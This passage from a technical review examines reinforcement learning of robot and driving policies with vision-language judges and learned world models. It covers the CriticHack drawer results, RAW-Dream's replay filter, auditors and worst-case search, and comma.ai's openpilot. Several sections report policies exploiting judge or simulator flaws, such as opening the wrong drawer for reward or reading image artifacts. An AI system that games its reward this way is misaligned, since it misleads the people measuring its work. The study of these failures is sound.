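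The new instructions did produce better policies. Across four tasks in the same simulator, including Assemble-Nut, policies trained with them beat those trained with every other vision-language judge in the comparison, and success rates rose by up to 40 per cent. In these tests, policies received one reward at the end of each episode instead of one per step, which leaves fewer chances to collect false rewards. On a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained on a hand-built success check.

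Some of the instructions are odd, though. One for closing a box with its cover doesn't mention the cover. Its criteria are whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top. Policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with more sensible instructions, but a longer search might find a way to meet these criteria with the box still open.

### More success, and more of the wrong drawer

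Training a judge on robot recordings should make it more reliable. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) did this with about 45,000 scored examples. They made failure examples by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, or by cutting the video short. These examples reduced the average error of their smaller judge from 1.450 to 0.845 on a scale from 1 to 5. On a real WidowX arm, training with rewards from the larger judge raised success at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person gave the rewards.

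*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on more than a million recordings, including many failures. The judge learns partly by predicting which of two attempts went better, so nobody has to score the failures. On a real arm, it raised a policy's success from 20 to 85 per cent. With RoboReward's smaller judge, the policy reached only 55 per cent in the same test, because that judge often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object.

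In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer has this fault too, and that a rising success rate can hide it. They trained policies in MuJoCo, an ordinary physics simulator, without a world model. The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. Robometer judges each attempt from the instruction and eight frames. Luo and colleagues measured the outcome from the drawers' positions, which Robometer does not receive. An attempt succeeds if it leaves the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if it misses that target and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

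Each training run used 5,040 attempts. For comparison, some policies trained on the simulator's own measurement of the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
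| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Measured drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer as the judge, success in the simulator rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures also rose by 10.9 points. On the real arm, wrong-object failures nearly tripled, while success rose so little that the increase could be due to chance. The last row of the table shows a repair, explained below.

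Training reduced total failures in the simulator from 83 to 73 per cent, but the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer doubled, from 17 to 34 per cent. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss this change and conclude that training had worked. Most of the original failures were harmless attempts that achieved little. Training turned some of them into successes and about as many into cases where the robot opened the wrong drawer. In a warehouse, this kind of error can be worse than a failed grasp, because the robot can retry the grasp but may ship a wrong item.

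### Why the judge's accuracy looks good

A common test of a judge measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer managed this 85 per cent of the time on the initial policy's attempts. That figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Robometer ranked successes above ordinary failures 91 per cent of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Only 17 per cent of the failures were wrong-object failures, so they barely affected the overall score. Lee and colleagues had found that a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts predicts how well policies learn from that judge, with a correlation of 0.83. That correlation can hold for average success even if the judge still rewards one particular mistake.

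The judge doesn't even have to prefer the mistake to a success. If training maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best new policy satisfies

new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so ordinary failures must have scored about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both beat the average, and both grow at the expense of the rest.

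Stronger optimisation favours whichever outcome gets the highest scores. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simpler policy that only chooses among 24 fixed random-noise patterns. In one GRPO run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so by then the problem was visible in the success rate.

In a second task, the robot has to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the theory to predict whether wrong-cube stacks would increase in each of three arrangements. In the arrangement where they had predicted an increase, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, they fell from 18 per cent to zero.

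A developer can run the same check by labelling a few hundred attempts by the initial policy and comparing the judge's average scores for each outcome. Its predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the check only covers mistakes that someone has thought to label.

### What repairs the judge

Rewriting the prompt helps if the judge can detect the difference the prompt describes. Robometer apparently can't detect which drawer an instruction means. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave a higher average score to attempts that opened the middle one (0.75 against 0.60). Gumbsch and colleagues' method would probably miss this fault, because it tunes the prompt on successful demonstrations, in which the robot never handles the wrong object. Wording can also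 cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines judges whose reward for the same attempt changes when someone paraphrases the instruction.

Training on more failure examples helps if they are the right kind. RoboReward's training data included videos with mismatched instructions, yet RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures the same average score as successes, 0.95 out of 1. The mismatches may have been too easy to spot. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is paired with the instruction to clean the pot. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the right action on a neighbouring object.

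They also trained a small classifier on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, many of them by policies that had already trained against a judge. In runs that started from a different initial policy, training on Robometer's scores raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Training on the classifier's scores raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. The classifier approach requires a new set of labels for every task.

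Training on broad robot data doesn't guarantee a reliable judge either, as the results for Robometer and RoboReward show. The training may also fail to transfer to simulation. In Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies trained on RoboReward's scores learned almost nothing, possibly because RoboReward was trained on recordings of real robots.

The cleanest fix used the objects' measured positions. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues' program moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, renders the images again and sends them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Policies trained this way did as well as those trained on the measured drawer opening, and nobody had to label attempts. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, cut success from 17 to 5 per cent because nearly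 all successful attempts also nudge another drawer.

A measurement can also be a poor test of success if it measures the wrong thing. The hand-built check in the pot experiment tested only whether the gripper had reached the right place, so a robot that dropped the lid on the way could still have passed.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that stores the position of every object, and a video world model has no such record. Assemble-Nut and CriticHack both took place in ordinary simulators, and the RoboReward and Robometer trials on real arms used real camera images. In all of these, only the judge could be wrong about what had happened. VLAW and World-VLA-Loop combine both sources of error, as does World-Gymnast, in which GPT-4o judged imagined videos. So does a test by Liang and colleagues, who used Robometer to rank futures imagined by a model called DreamZero and raised success from 20 to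 70 per cent. (*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compares several judges inside a world model, as the next section describes.)

The errors can also combine if a developer trains the video model itself to get higher scores from a judge. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) shows generated robot videos that score highly even though the task goes wrong in them.

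To find out which error is more common, a developer can record a few hundred real attempts and have the judge score each one twice, once on the real video and once on the world model's prediction for the same actions. False rewards on the real videos come from the judge. False rewards that appear only on the predicted videos come either from the world model or from a judge that is less accurate on generated images, and a person can tell which by watching those clips.

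## Discarding imagined successes that do not hold up

A developer can use a few hundred real attempts to estimate how often a video model and its judge produce false rewards. That estimate does not identify which of the next ten thousand imagined successes are false, and running each of them on a robot would defeat the purpose of training in a model. Developers therefore want a quick test that flags doubtful successes during training.

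### What replaces an ensemble

For small models, disagreement within an ensemble can serve as a test of whether an imagined success will hold up. This is rarely practical for video models. Five copies of a model with 5 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, need 50 gigabytes of memory just to store the parameters. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes ensembles as generally intractable at this scale.

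Ensembles also fail to detect some errors, and more computing wouldn't fix this. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examines world models that work from the output of a fixed image encoder, and finds that a situation can be new even when the model's input looks familiar. If a familiar-looking box is unusually heavy, for example, every network in the ensemble receives familiar features and makes the same wrong prediction.

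Mei and colleagues' substitute, called C3, adds one small network to a single video model. This network, a probe, takes the video model's internal features and estimates how likely each small piece of the compressed video is to be accurate. A piece counts as accurate if it differs from the real recording by no more than a chosen threshold. In one version, the probe learns by minimising

(q − y)²

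where q is its stated confidence and y is 1 for an accurate piece and 0 otherwise. This loss rewards honest probabilities. If pieces of a certain kind are accurate 70 per cent of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, whereas a confidence of 1 gives 0.30.

On 83 held-out recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm demonstrations, the probe's confidence was fairly well calibrated, differing from the actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. But its correlation with the size of the error was only −0.15. These results are compatible because, if 70 per cent of pieces were accurate, a probe that gave every piece a confidence of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the inaccurate ones.

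On recordings of a WidowX arm, the best version reached a correlation of −0.37. In a separate comparison, Mei and colleagues generated several videos for the same actions and used the variation between them as the warning signal. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, compared with −0.36 for the probe, so repeated generation was at least as informative but took more computing.

The probe can show where a video goes wrong. For example, it gives low confidence to the area where a green object appears from nowhere in the gripper. It also stayed well calibrated on 50 real trajectories with strange lighting, clutter or unfamiliar objects. However, the theoretical guarantee covers only situations like the training data, and Mei and colleagues did not let a planner or policy search the model. The probe estimates whether the picture is right, not whether the task succeeded, and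 a failure such as a dropped screw may affect only a few pieces of the video.

### Replaying each success with fresh noise

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* also uses the variation between generated videos, but applies it to the judge's verdict. Its system, RAW-Dream, trains policies on tasks that were not in its world model's training data, which makes hallucinated successes more likely. The world model is a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, trained on attempts at 90 LIBERO tasks. RAW-Dream first trains the policy to imitate one demonstration of each new task, then trains it in the world model with GRPO.

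The generator can produce different videos from the same actions when it starts from different random noise. RAW-Dream's dual-noise verification uses this variation.

1. The policy produces eight imagined rollouts from the same starting image.
2. The judge, Qwen3-VL, marks each one as a success or a failure.
3. For every success, the video model replays exactly the same actions with fresh noise.
4. The judge scores the new video.
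5. If the second verdict is failure, the program discards the rollout.

The program compares verdicts instead of pixels because two videos can differ in harmless details and still both show the bowl on the plate. It replays only the successes, so video generation takes about 1.3 times as long as without the filter.

The program gives a discarded rollout the average reward of the remaining rollouts, so its advantage is zero and it doesn't count as a failure. If the program flags more than two of the eight rollouts in a group, it drops the whole group. Discarding one success has the side effect of reinforcing the others more, because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If the filter flags one of two successes among eight rollouts, the advantage of the other rises from 1.62 to about 2.45. A false success that passes the filter can therefore influence the policy more than it would have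 without the filter.

The next table gives percentage success rates in the LIBERO simulator. The adapted world model had also trained on the ten demonstrations per suite that the policy imitated.

| Suite | Imitation only | Unadapted model, no filter | Unadapted model, filter | Adapted model, no filter | Adapted model, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 54.6 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
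| Object | 46.4 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Goal | 52.2 | 56.8 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| Long | 20.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 30.8 | 36.6 |
| Average | 43.4 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 57.1 |

The filter added 2.9 points with the unadapted model and 2.6 with the adapted one. Each average covers 2,000 test episodes, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and either gain could be due to chance. But the filter probably has a small real effect, because it helped in all eight comparisons and helped most on the long tasks, where random variation has more steps to build up.

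Improving the world model helped more. Adding the ten demonstrations to its training data raised the unfiltered average by 5.1 points, and fine-tuning it on 500 attempts per suite raised the filtered average to 66.0.

Filtering helped little on the Object suite, where the model was too poor for it to work well. The suite's objects were new to the unadapted model, and its predictions were much worse there than on the other suites. Without the filter, the policy's success rose from 46.4 to 53.2 per cent after ten updates and fell back to 46.0 after twenty. This is what we would expect if the policy first learned something useful and then started to exploit the model's errors, although a single run can't establish that. With the filter, success was 49.0 per cent after ten updates and 47.2 after twenty. That final figure is 1.2 points higher than without the filter, but stopping the unfiltered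 run at ten updates would have gained 7.2 points.

The choice of judge mattered more than the filter. All of these averages come from training without it.

| Judge | Unadapted model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, with no robot-specific training | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer, whose training data include LIBERO | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Classifier trained on the ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |

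The small classifier made the policies worse than imitation alone, which had reached 43.4 per cent. It had learned from ten clean demonstrations and misjudged the video model's less tidy output. Qwen3-VL did about as well as Robometer but was weak on the Goal suite. On real simulator recordings from that suite, only 61 per cent of the attempts it accepted had succeeded, and it accepted only about a quarter of the successful ones. Running the same judge a second time can correct random errors, but not errors caused by misinterpreting the task.

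The physical test used an AgileX Piper arm and three demonstrations per task. The world model's only recordings of that arm were four hours of people freely moving objects around with it. Each entry is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Task | Imitation only | After training with RAW-Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 12 | 15 |
| Place a pot on the stove | 22 | 27 |
| Put a spoon in a bowl | 11 | 20 |
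| Place a cup in a pot | 15 | 24 |
| Average success | 50.0% | 71.7% |

This is a large improvement to get from a model that had no recordings of the four test scenes. It doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the physical trials didn't include a policy trained without it. In simulation, the filter accounted for about a third of the total gain with the unadapted model and a fifth with the adapted one.

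### Errors that survive a replay

Suppose the video model and judge show success for an action sequence in a fraction q of random draws. The sequence earns a reward with probability q without the filter and q² with it, because the filter requires it to succeed twice.

The earlier policy has a real success rate of 30 per cent. Its good attempts look successful 90 per cent of the time and its failing ones 40 per cent, so without the filter, 51 per cent of its rewards are false. If every failing sequence has the same 40 per cent chance of looking successful, its chance of looking successful in both the original run and the replay is 16 per cent, and the share of false rewards falls to 32 per cent.

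But the figure of 40 per cent could also arise if the model always showed success for four failing sequences in ten and never for the other six. The replay would then remove none of the false successes but still discard some real ones, so the share of false rewards would rise slightly, to 54 per cent. Ten replays would be no better than one, since an error with q equal to 1 passes every replay.

A trained model probably makes both unstable errors, which the filter removes, and stable ones, which it leaves for the policy to find. Optimism bias can produce the same false success with any noise, so a replay misses it, and Hansen and Wang's seed variance can miss it for the same reason. Training makes this problem worse over time because the policy shifts towards whatever earns rewards most reliably, and among the failing sequences those are the ones with q near 1.

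### An auditor trained on executed outcomes

Detecting a stable error takes information from outside the model. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) get it by comparing imagined outcomes with executed ones. From each of 8,000 starting positions in LIBERO, they ran four short action sequences in the simulator and had the video model Cosmos-Predict2 imagine the same sequences, which gave 32,000 pairs. Each sequence has at most eight commands and lasts no more than 0.4 seconds, so the pairs measure the quality of a movement rather than task completion.

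The simulator's measurements give every sequence five scores between 0 and 1, which combine into one value:

value = (0.35 × progress + 0.30 × correct goal + 0.20 × handling + 0.15 × stability) × (0.35 + 0.65 × safety)

A movement that is perfect except for a safety score of zero keeps about a third of its value. (Two further rules cap the value of unsafe or unproductive movements.)

A reward model learns to predict this value from the imagined video, the instruction and the actions. A second network, the auditor, then learns to recognise when the prediction is much too high. In its training data, a case counts as overestimated if the predicted value is at least 0.58, the executed value is at most 0.42, and the gap between them is at least 0.20. The auditor has only about 25,000 parameters. Its inputs are the reward model's scores and uncertainty, along with simple video features such as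 sharpness and amount of movement.

Kong and colleagues used the pair of networks to improve a set of training examples. For each starting position there is an existing example and four alternatives. The program takes the sequence with the highest predicted value and substitutes it for the existing example only if

predicted advantage > 0.15 and audit risk ≤ 0.50

The replacement counts in the table come from 384 test positions. The last column gives the average success of policies trained on 800 examples chosen by the same rules.

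| Rule | Examples replaced | Replacements worse than the original | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every original | 0 | – | 73.25% |
| Take the highest predicted value | 310 | 219 | 74.23% |
| Also require an advantage above 0.15 | 186 | 121 | 74.78% |
| Also require a low audit risk | 111 | 59 | 76.25% |

The full method gained 3.00 points, 1.47 of them from the audit. More than half of the audited replacements were still worse than the originals, but the gains from the better ones outweighed the losses from the worse ones.

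Some of the 1.47-point gain came from replacing fewer examples. When Kong and colleagues made the same number of replacements but chose those with the largest predicted advantage, success was 75.55 per cent, so the auditor's judgement of risk accounts for the remaining 0.70 points. The gain held in all three training runs, but the runs used the same selected examples, so they don't test whether another selection would do as well. Success rose by 5.7 points on the suite of long tasks but fell by 1.0 on the Goal suite.

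Kong and colleagues also measured how much information the imagined video provides. They trained three reward models with different inputs and tested how often each one picked the best of the five sequences. Random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

| Input to the reward model | Best sequence chosen |
|---|---|
| First image, instruction and actions | 29.9% |
| The same, with the imagined video | 33.1% |
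| The same, with a recorded video | 50.5% |

The imagined video added only three points to what the first image and the actions already provided, while the recorded video added more than twenty. The imagined video therefore omitted or misrepresented most of the useful visual information, and improving the judge cannot recover it. Even with recorded video, the reward model chose the best sequence only half the time.

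The experiment is further from practice than its title suggests. The policy learned by imitating the executed versions of the selected sequences, so the simulator had to run every candidate first. Anyone with those executions could choose by measured value and skip the imagined videos. The experiment tests whether an auditor can recognise overestimates, and the auditor does this moderately well. Among the replacements proposed on predicted value alone, 23 per cent of the riskiest fifth were severe overestimates, compared with 2 per cent of the safest fifth. But the candidates were fixed in advance, so no policy could learn which actions produce both a high score and a low audit risk.

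The robot test has a similar gap. With a JAKA S5 arm, Kong and colleagues recorded 300 attempts at three tasks and had the method choose one attempt from each group of five. Auditing raised the number of tasks completed without collisions or wrong objects from 35 to 42 out of 60, but the total number completed rose only from 45 to 47. In one group, the auditor rejected the top-scoring attempt at pushing a block, in which the arm had also knocked an obstacle aside. All the videos were real recordings, so these results concern errors by the reward model, not hallucinated video.

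*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a learned reliability score within GRPO to reduce the influence of doubtful rollouts instead of discarding them. It trains the score on hand-designed measures of error, including differences in image features and inconsistent depth, and acknowledges that these may not capture every kind of hallucination.

### Searching for the worst plausible outcome

A replay takes one more random draw from the video model. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for a draw that goes badly. For fixed actions and a fixed starting image, the noise completely determines the video, so looking for a bad outcome means looking for the noise that produces it. The ideal plan would then be

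the action sequence that minimises [the highest cost over all plausible noise]

Someone first describes the failure as a question, such as whether coffee beans have spilled. A vision-language model estimates the probability of "yes" for the generated video. The program works out which change to the video would raise that probability and shifts the noise in the same direction. It repeats this ten times for a robot arm and keeps the worst video.

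An unrestricted search could produce nonsense, because the video model has only learned to turn ordinary random noise into video. For the arm, this noise is a vector of 57,600 numbers, and its Euclidean length is almost always within two or three units of 240, the square root of 57,600. StressDream penalises noise whose length deviates from 240 or whose numbers form patterns.

Seo and colleagues tested the restriction on a simulated car whose steering reverses at random 20 per cent of the time. They simulated each action sequence 10,000 times to establish which ones could lead to a crash. With the restriction, the search found most of the possible crashes and seldom produced an impossible one. Without the restriction, it often produced impossible crashes.

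For robot arms, Seo and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which they trained further on successes and failures in six tasks. Given the actions from 100 real failures, the steered model showed failure in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent without steering. It also showed failure for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these attempts were risky and succeeded by luck, which is plausible for a robot carrying an open bag of coffee beans. Still, the 94 per cent means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that always showed failure would score 100 per cent.

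The policy experiment is more persuasive. Seo and colleagues had 40 successful demonstrations of each task. They steered an imagined version of each demonstration towards failure, and if the imagined version failed, they gave the demonstration a tenth of the normal weight. A π0.5 policy trained with these weights succeeded in 71 per cent of trials on the robot, compared with 39 per cent for a policy trained on the same demonstrations weighted equally. There were 20 trials per task.

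Unlike RAW-Dream's physical test, this one changes only the remedy. A third policy, with weights from unsteered videos, would have shown how much of the gain came from the search. Wrong predictions could also do only limited harm in this use of a world model, because every demonstration had really succeeded. They could waste a good example but could not train the policy on a false success.

The search can't find a failure that the model is unable to generate. When Seo and colleagues steered a driving model that had never learned about collisions, the other car vanished instead of crashing. The search can also exploit the vision-language model, raising the probability of "yes" without meaningfully changing the video. And it is slow. On a single graphics processor, generating a 2.5-second driving clip took one to two minutes without steering and about half an hour with it. At that rate, steering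 one such clip for each of the 25,600 imagined attempts in the WoVR+ experiment would take almost a year and a half. Videos of an arm are smaller, but steering still multiplies the number of generations by ten, which is hard to fit into policy training.

### What each remedy catches and costs

No experiment compares these remedies on the same tasks. The table is based on how they work and on the results so far.

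| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise or end rollouts where an ensemble disagrees | Steps that separately trained networks predict differently | Errors that all the networks share | Several complete models |
| Confidence probe | Parts of the video that probably differ from reality | Small errors that decide the task, and possibly unfamiliar situations | One small network |
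| Replay and discard | Successes that depend on the random noise | Errors that recur with any noise, and repeated misjudgements | About 30% more generation time |
| Auditor | Overestimates like those in past executions | New kinds of overestimate | Thousands of executed comparisons |
| Worst-case search | Rare failures that the model can generate | Failures that it cannot generate | Ten to twenty generations per clip |

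The remedies also treat a doubtful success differently. MOPO and MOReL lower its reward, whereas RAW-Dream's filter discards the rollout, so the policy learns nothing from it. Discarding is the mildest option when the flag is often wrong, but it doesn't discourage the policy from trying the same thing again. Worst-case search is the harshest, since one bad outcome among many good ones can be enough to reject an action. That suits a robot carrying glass, but it would rule out many useful movements for a robot sorting parcels, where a failed grasp wastes a few seconds.

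Replay and worst-case search differ greatly when the model rarely predicts a failure. If an action fails in reality but the model predicts failure in only 5 per cent of draws, one replay catches it 5 per cent of the time and ten replays catch it 40 per cent of the time. A steered worst-case search could find the failure in ten steps, using about as many generations as the ten replays. If the model never predicts the failure, all three methods miss it, and only a comparison with real outcomes can help.

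A developer could therefore replay imagined successes throughout training, because this takes little compute, and reserve the worst-case search for a few hundred demonstrations or a final check. The limited real trials would be best used to test imagined successes that have passed the replay. Each of these is either a real success or a stable error that more imagined video will not reveal, and each stable error can be used to train an auditor. An auditor trained only on the first policy's attempts would have seen few such errors, so it would need new trials as the policy changes, much as WoVR's video model needed new recordings.

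## A driving policy trained in a world model and used on the road

A company whose customers use its product every day routinely collects new trials, which are expensive for a laboratory to run. Comma.ai sells a $999 device that sits on a car's windscreen and runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that can steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watches the road. In March 2026 the company released version 0.11, whose driving policy it had trained in a learned simulator. The release post, *openpilot 0.11*, describes it as the first robot policy trained this way to reach real users, as far as comma.ai knows.

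### Which versions used a learned simulator

A driving policy needs its simulator to supply the images the cameras would record after each movement and a target, the path the car should take from there. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai describe how the company produces both. It replaced its hand-built methods one at a time.

| Version | Source of the images | Source of the target |
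|---|---|---|
| 0.8.15 (steering) and 0.9.0 (speed) | Recorded images, shifted to a new viewpoint | Hand-coded planner |
| 0.10, August 2025 | Recorded images, shifted to a new viewpoint | World model |
| 0.11, March 2026 | World model | World model |

The newest release, 0.11.2, followed on 23 October 2026.

Comma.ai calls the policy in openpilot 0.11 "fully trained" in a learned simulation, which is a slight overstatement. The policy is a small network that uses the output of a larger vision network, which was trained on recordings. Many users also get only the policy's steering, which is standard, because its speed control is part of Experimental mode, an option that *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced. *openpilot 0.10* sets version 1.0 as the goal for making speed control standard too.

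### Shifting a recorded image

Recordings of human drivers mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. A policy that only imitates them doesn't learn what to do when the car is half a metre off centre, so its small errors add up and the car drifts. To learn to recover, it has to practise from positions that the recordings don't include.

Comma.ai's older method, reprojection, estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a new position. For a small sideways movement, each object moves across the image by

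shift in pixels = f × sideways movement / distance

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the car moves one metre. A parked van 20 metres away should shift by 50 pixels. If the program wrongly puts the van at 25 metres, it shifts by only 40, which leaves it 10 pixels out of place. After a movement of four metres the error would be 40 pixels. Comma.ai typically kept the movement below four metres to limit such errors.

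The company's post accompanying *Learning to Drive from a World Model* lists other flaws. The program has to invent whatever the original camera could not see, such as the road behind the van. Reflections and headlight beams come out wrong, especially at night. Other drivers never react, even when the simulated car swerves towards them.

### How the policy cheats

Because these flaws grow with the movement, a policy can use them to tell how far the car has strayed. If the simulator puts the car a metre too far left, the policy should steer right. It can learn to do this from the lane or from the smear beside the van. Both lower its training error, but a real camera image has no smear, so a policy that relies on one would not steer back. Comma.ai calls this cheating, or shortcut learning. The Doom agent caused false predictions by moving in certain ways, whereas the driving policy uses a clue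 in the images.

Cheating affected versions that customers used. An early version that drove without relying on lane lines tended to stay close to one side, and comma.ai reduced this by improving its measures against cheating. Later, cars in Experimental mode tended to keep whatever speed they started at, so one might drive at 55 miles an hour indefinitely on an empty motorway.

Comma.ai's engineers traced part of the speed problem to pitch, the slight tilt of a car's nose up when it accelerates or down when it brakes. The simulator changed the car's speed without changing the tilt to match, and the policy could exploit this. One likely explanation is that the tilt left in the recorded images revealed what the human driver had done. On the road, the tilt comes from the policy's own driving, so a policy that relied on it would tend to keep doing what it was already doing.

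The engineers tested policies on an empty motorway from several starting speeds. None of nine runs settled at a good speed with the original simulator, but two of six did after the engineers added realistic tilt. Comma.ai describes this as a large improvement, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance. *openpilot 0.11* also attributes the poor speed control to reprojection, which could simulate only small changes of speed.

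### Limiting what reaches the policy

Correcting the simulator by hand, as with the tilt, works only for flaws that someone has found. Comma.ai also adds noise during training, including to the pitch, which makes faint clues less reliable.

A more general measure is to limit how much information passes from the images to the policy. The company's release notes, *Releases*, give this limit as about 700 bits for version 0.9.0. By comparison, two uncompressed colour images of 128 by 256 pixels, the size its newer simulator uses, hold about 1.6 million bits. With so few bits, the network should keep lane edges and the car ahead and drop faint smears.

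The limit makes a shortcut compete with useful information for space, but it doesn't rule the shortcut out, because a shortcut may need very few bits. Four bits are enough to distinguish 16 distances from the lane's centre. Too tight a limit also made the policy worse, as too much caution did with the uncertainty penalty. The same notes credit the increase to 700 bits, ten times the previous amount, with making the model "dramatically more accurate".

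### Generating the road and the way back

The learned simulator generates new images instead of shifting old ones. A compressor reduces each pair of camera images from 196,608 numbers to 16,384. A network with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, then predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the car's movement. The simulated video has five frames per second, and one graphics processor can generate 12.2 frames per second, so the simulator runs more than twice as fast as real time.

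Training goes through these steps.

1. The world model receives two seconds of recorded video, and one second of video from later in the same recording.
2. The policy chooses a movement, and the program adds disturbances such as delayed steering.
3. The world model generates the next frame for the resulting movement.
4. It also outputs a plan for getting from there to the position in the later video.
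5. The simulation continues for up to seven seconds, and the policy learns to predict the plan without having access to the later video.

Comma.ai calls this use of the later video "future anchoring". Without it, the world model, like an imitation policy, is poor at recovering from deviations because the recordings contain few recoveries. In one demonstration, when the engineers pushed the simulated car half a metre to the left, the anchored model brought it back to the recorded path, but the unanchored one did not.

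Openpilot's training gives the policy a target path wherever it goes, without using a reward or a judge. The policy therefore gains nothing by steering towards a situation that the world model wrongly classifies as a success. This avoids much of the danger of a policy searching for high scores, so openpilot's record is weak evidence about the reinforcement learning that developers use for robot arms.

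Anchoring can also distort events. In some of comma.ai's examples, the world model turns a traffic light green so that the car can reach its recorded future. Ordinary recordings nearly always end safely, so simulations anchored to them should too. The policy therefore gets plenty of practice returning to a good path but little practice in situations where no good path remains.

| | Reprojection | Learned simulator |
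|---|---|---|
| New images | Recorded pixels, moved and patched | Generated frame by frame |
| Response to a commanded movement | Exact | Approximate |
| Changes of speed | Small | Larger |
| Start of a simulation | Can place the car off its path at once | Begins on the recorded path |
| Way to remove flaws | Better rules written by hand | More data and computing |

Comma.ai checks whether the world model follows commands by using a separate network to estimate the car's movement from the generated video. In early tests, the model responded weakly to actions, as video models of robot arms also do. The engineers strengthened the response with guidance, a technique that exaggerates the effect of the model's inputs on its prediction. According to *openpilot 0.10.3*, they also had to make the disturbances start from zero to train in the learned simulator. This is probably because the generated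 video has to continue from real frames, in which the car is where the human driver steered it.

### Whether a small policy can cheat

*openpilot 0.11* argues that a policy won't exploit its simulator's errors as long as it is smaller than the simulator, apparently because a small network can't model all the quirks of a large one. But a policy can find a shortcut by exploiting just one quirk, and the Doom controller exploited a world model more than 1,500 times its size. The way openpilot's policy is trained is a better reason for confidence than its size. The policy doesn't receive the simulator's internal state and isn't selected for a score, so it has fewer opportunities to exploit errors.

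Comma.ai found that generated images became measurably more similar to real ones with more data and computing. But a remaining error can still do harm if it is consistent.

### Results in simulation and on the road

In the motorway test, the 0.11 policy is "much more confident" in choosing a suitable speed than earlier policies, according to comma.ai. In another test, the engineers made the car deviate by a metre to either side in the learned simulator and then let it recover. The simulator produced the deviation accurately and kept the wide and narrow camera views consistent.

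The road evidence in the release post is that users of comma.ai's daily development version came to prefer Experimental mode to openpilot's conventional cruise control after comma.ai added the new model on 19 January 2026. This suggests that the better speed control carried over to real roads. However, people who install development software are unusually keen on new features, and a driver may prefer a mode that still makes rare, serious mistakes.

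Comma.ai's website counts about 415 million miles driven. *comma.ai openpilot*, a set of independent notes on version 0.11, already gives a total of over 300 million. At most about 115 million miles have therefore been driven since those notes, and some of these will have been in cars running older or modified software.

In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars in these crashes hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The regulator has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that the system may not have detected the vehicles or responded to them adequately.

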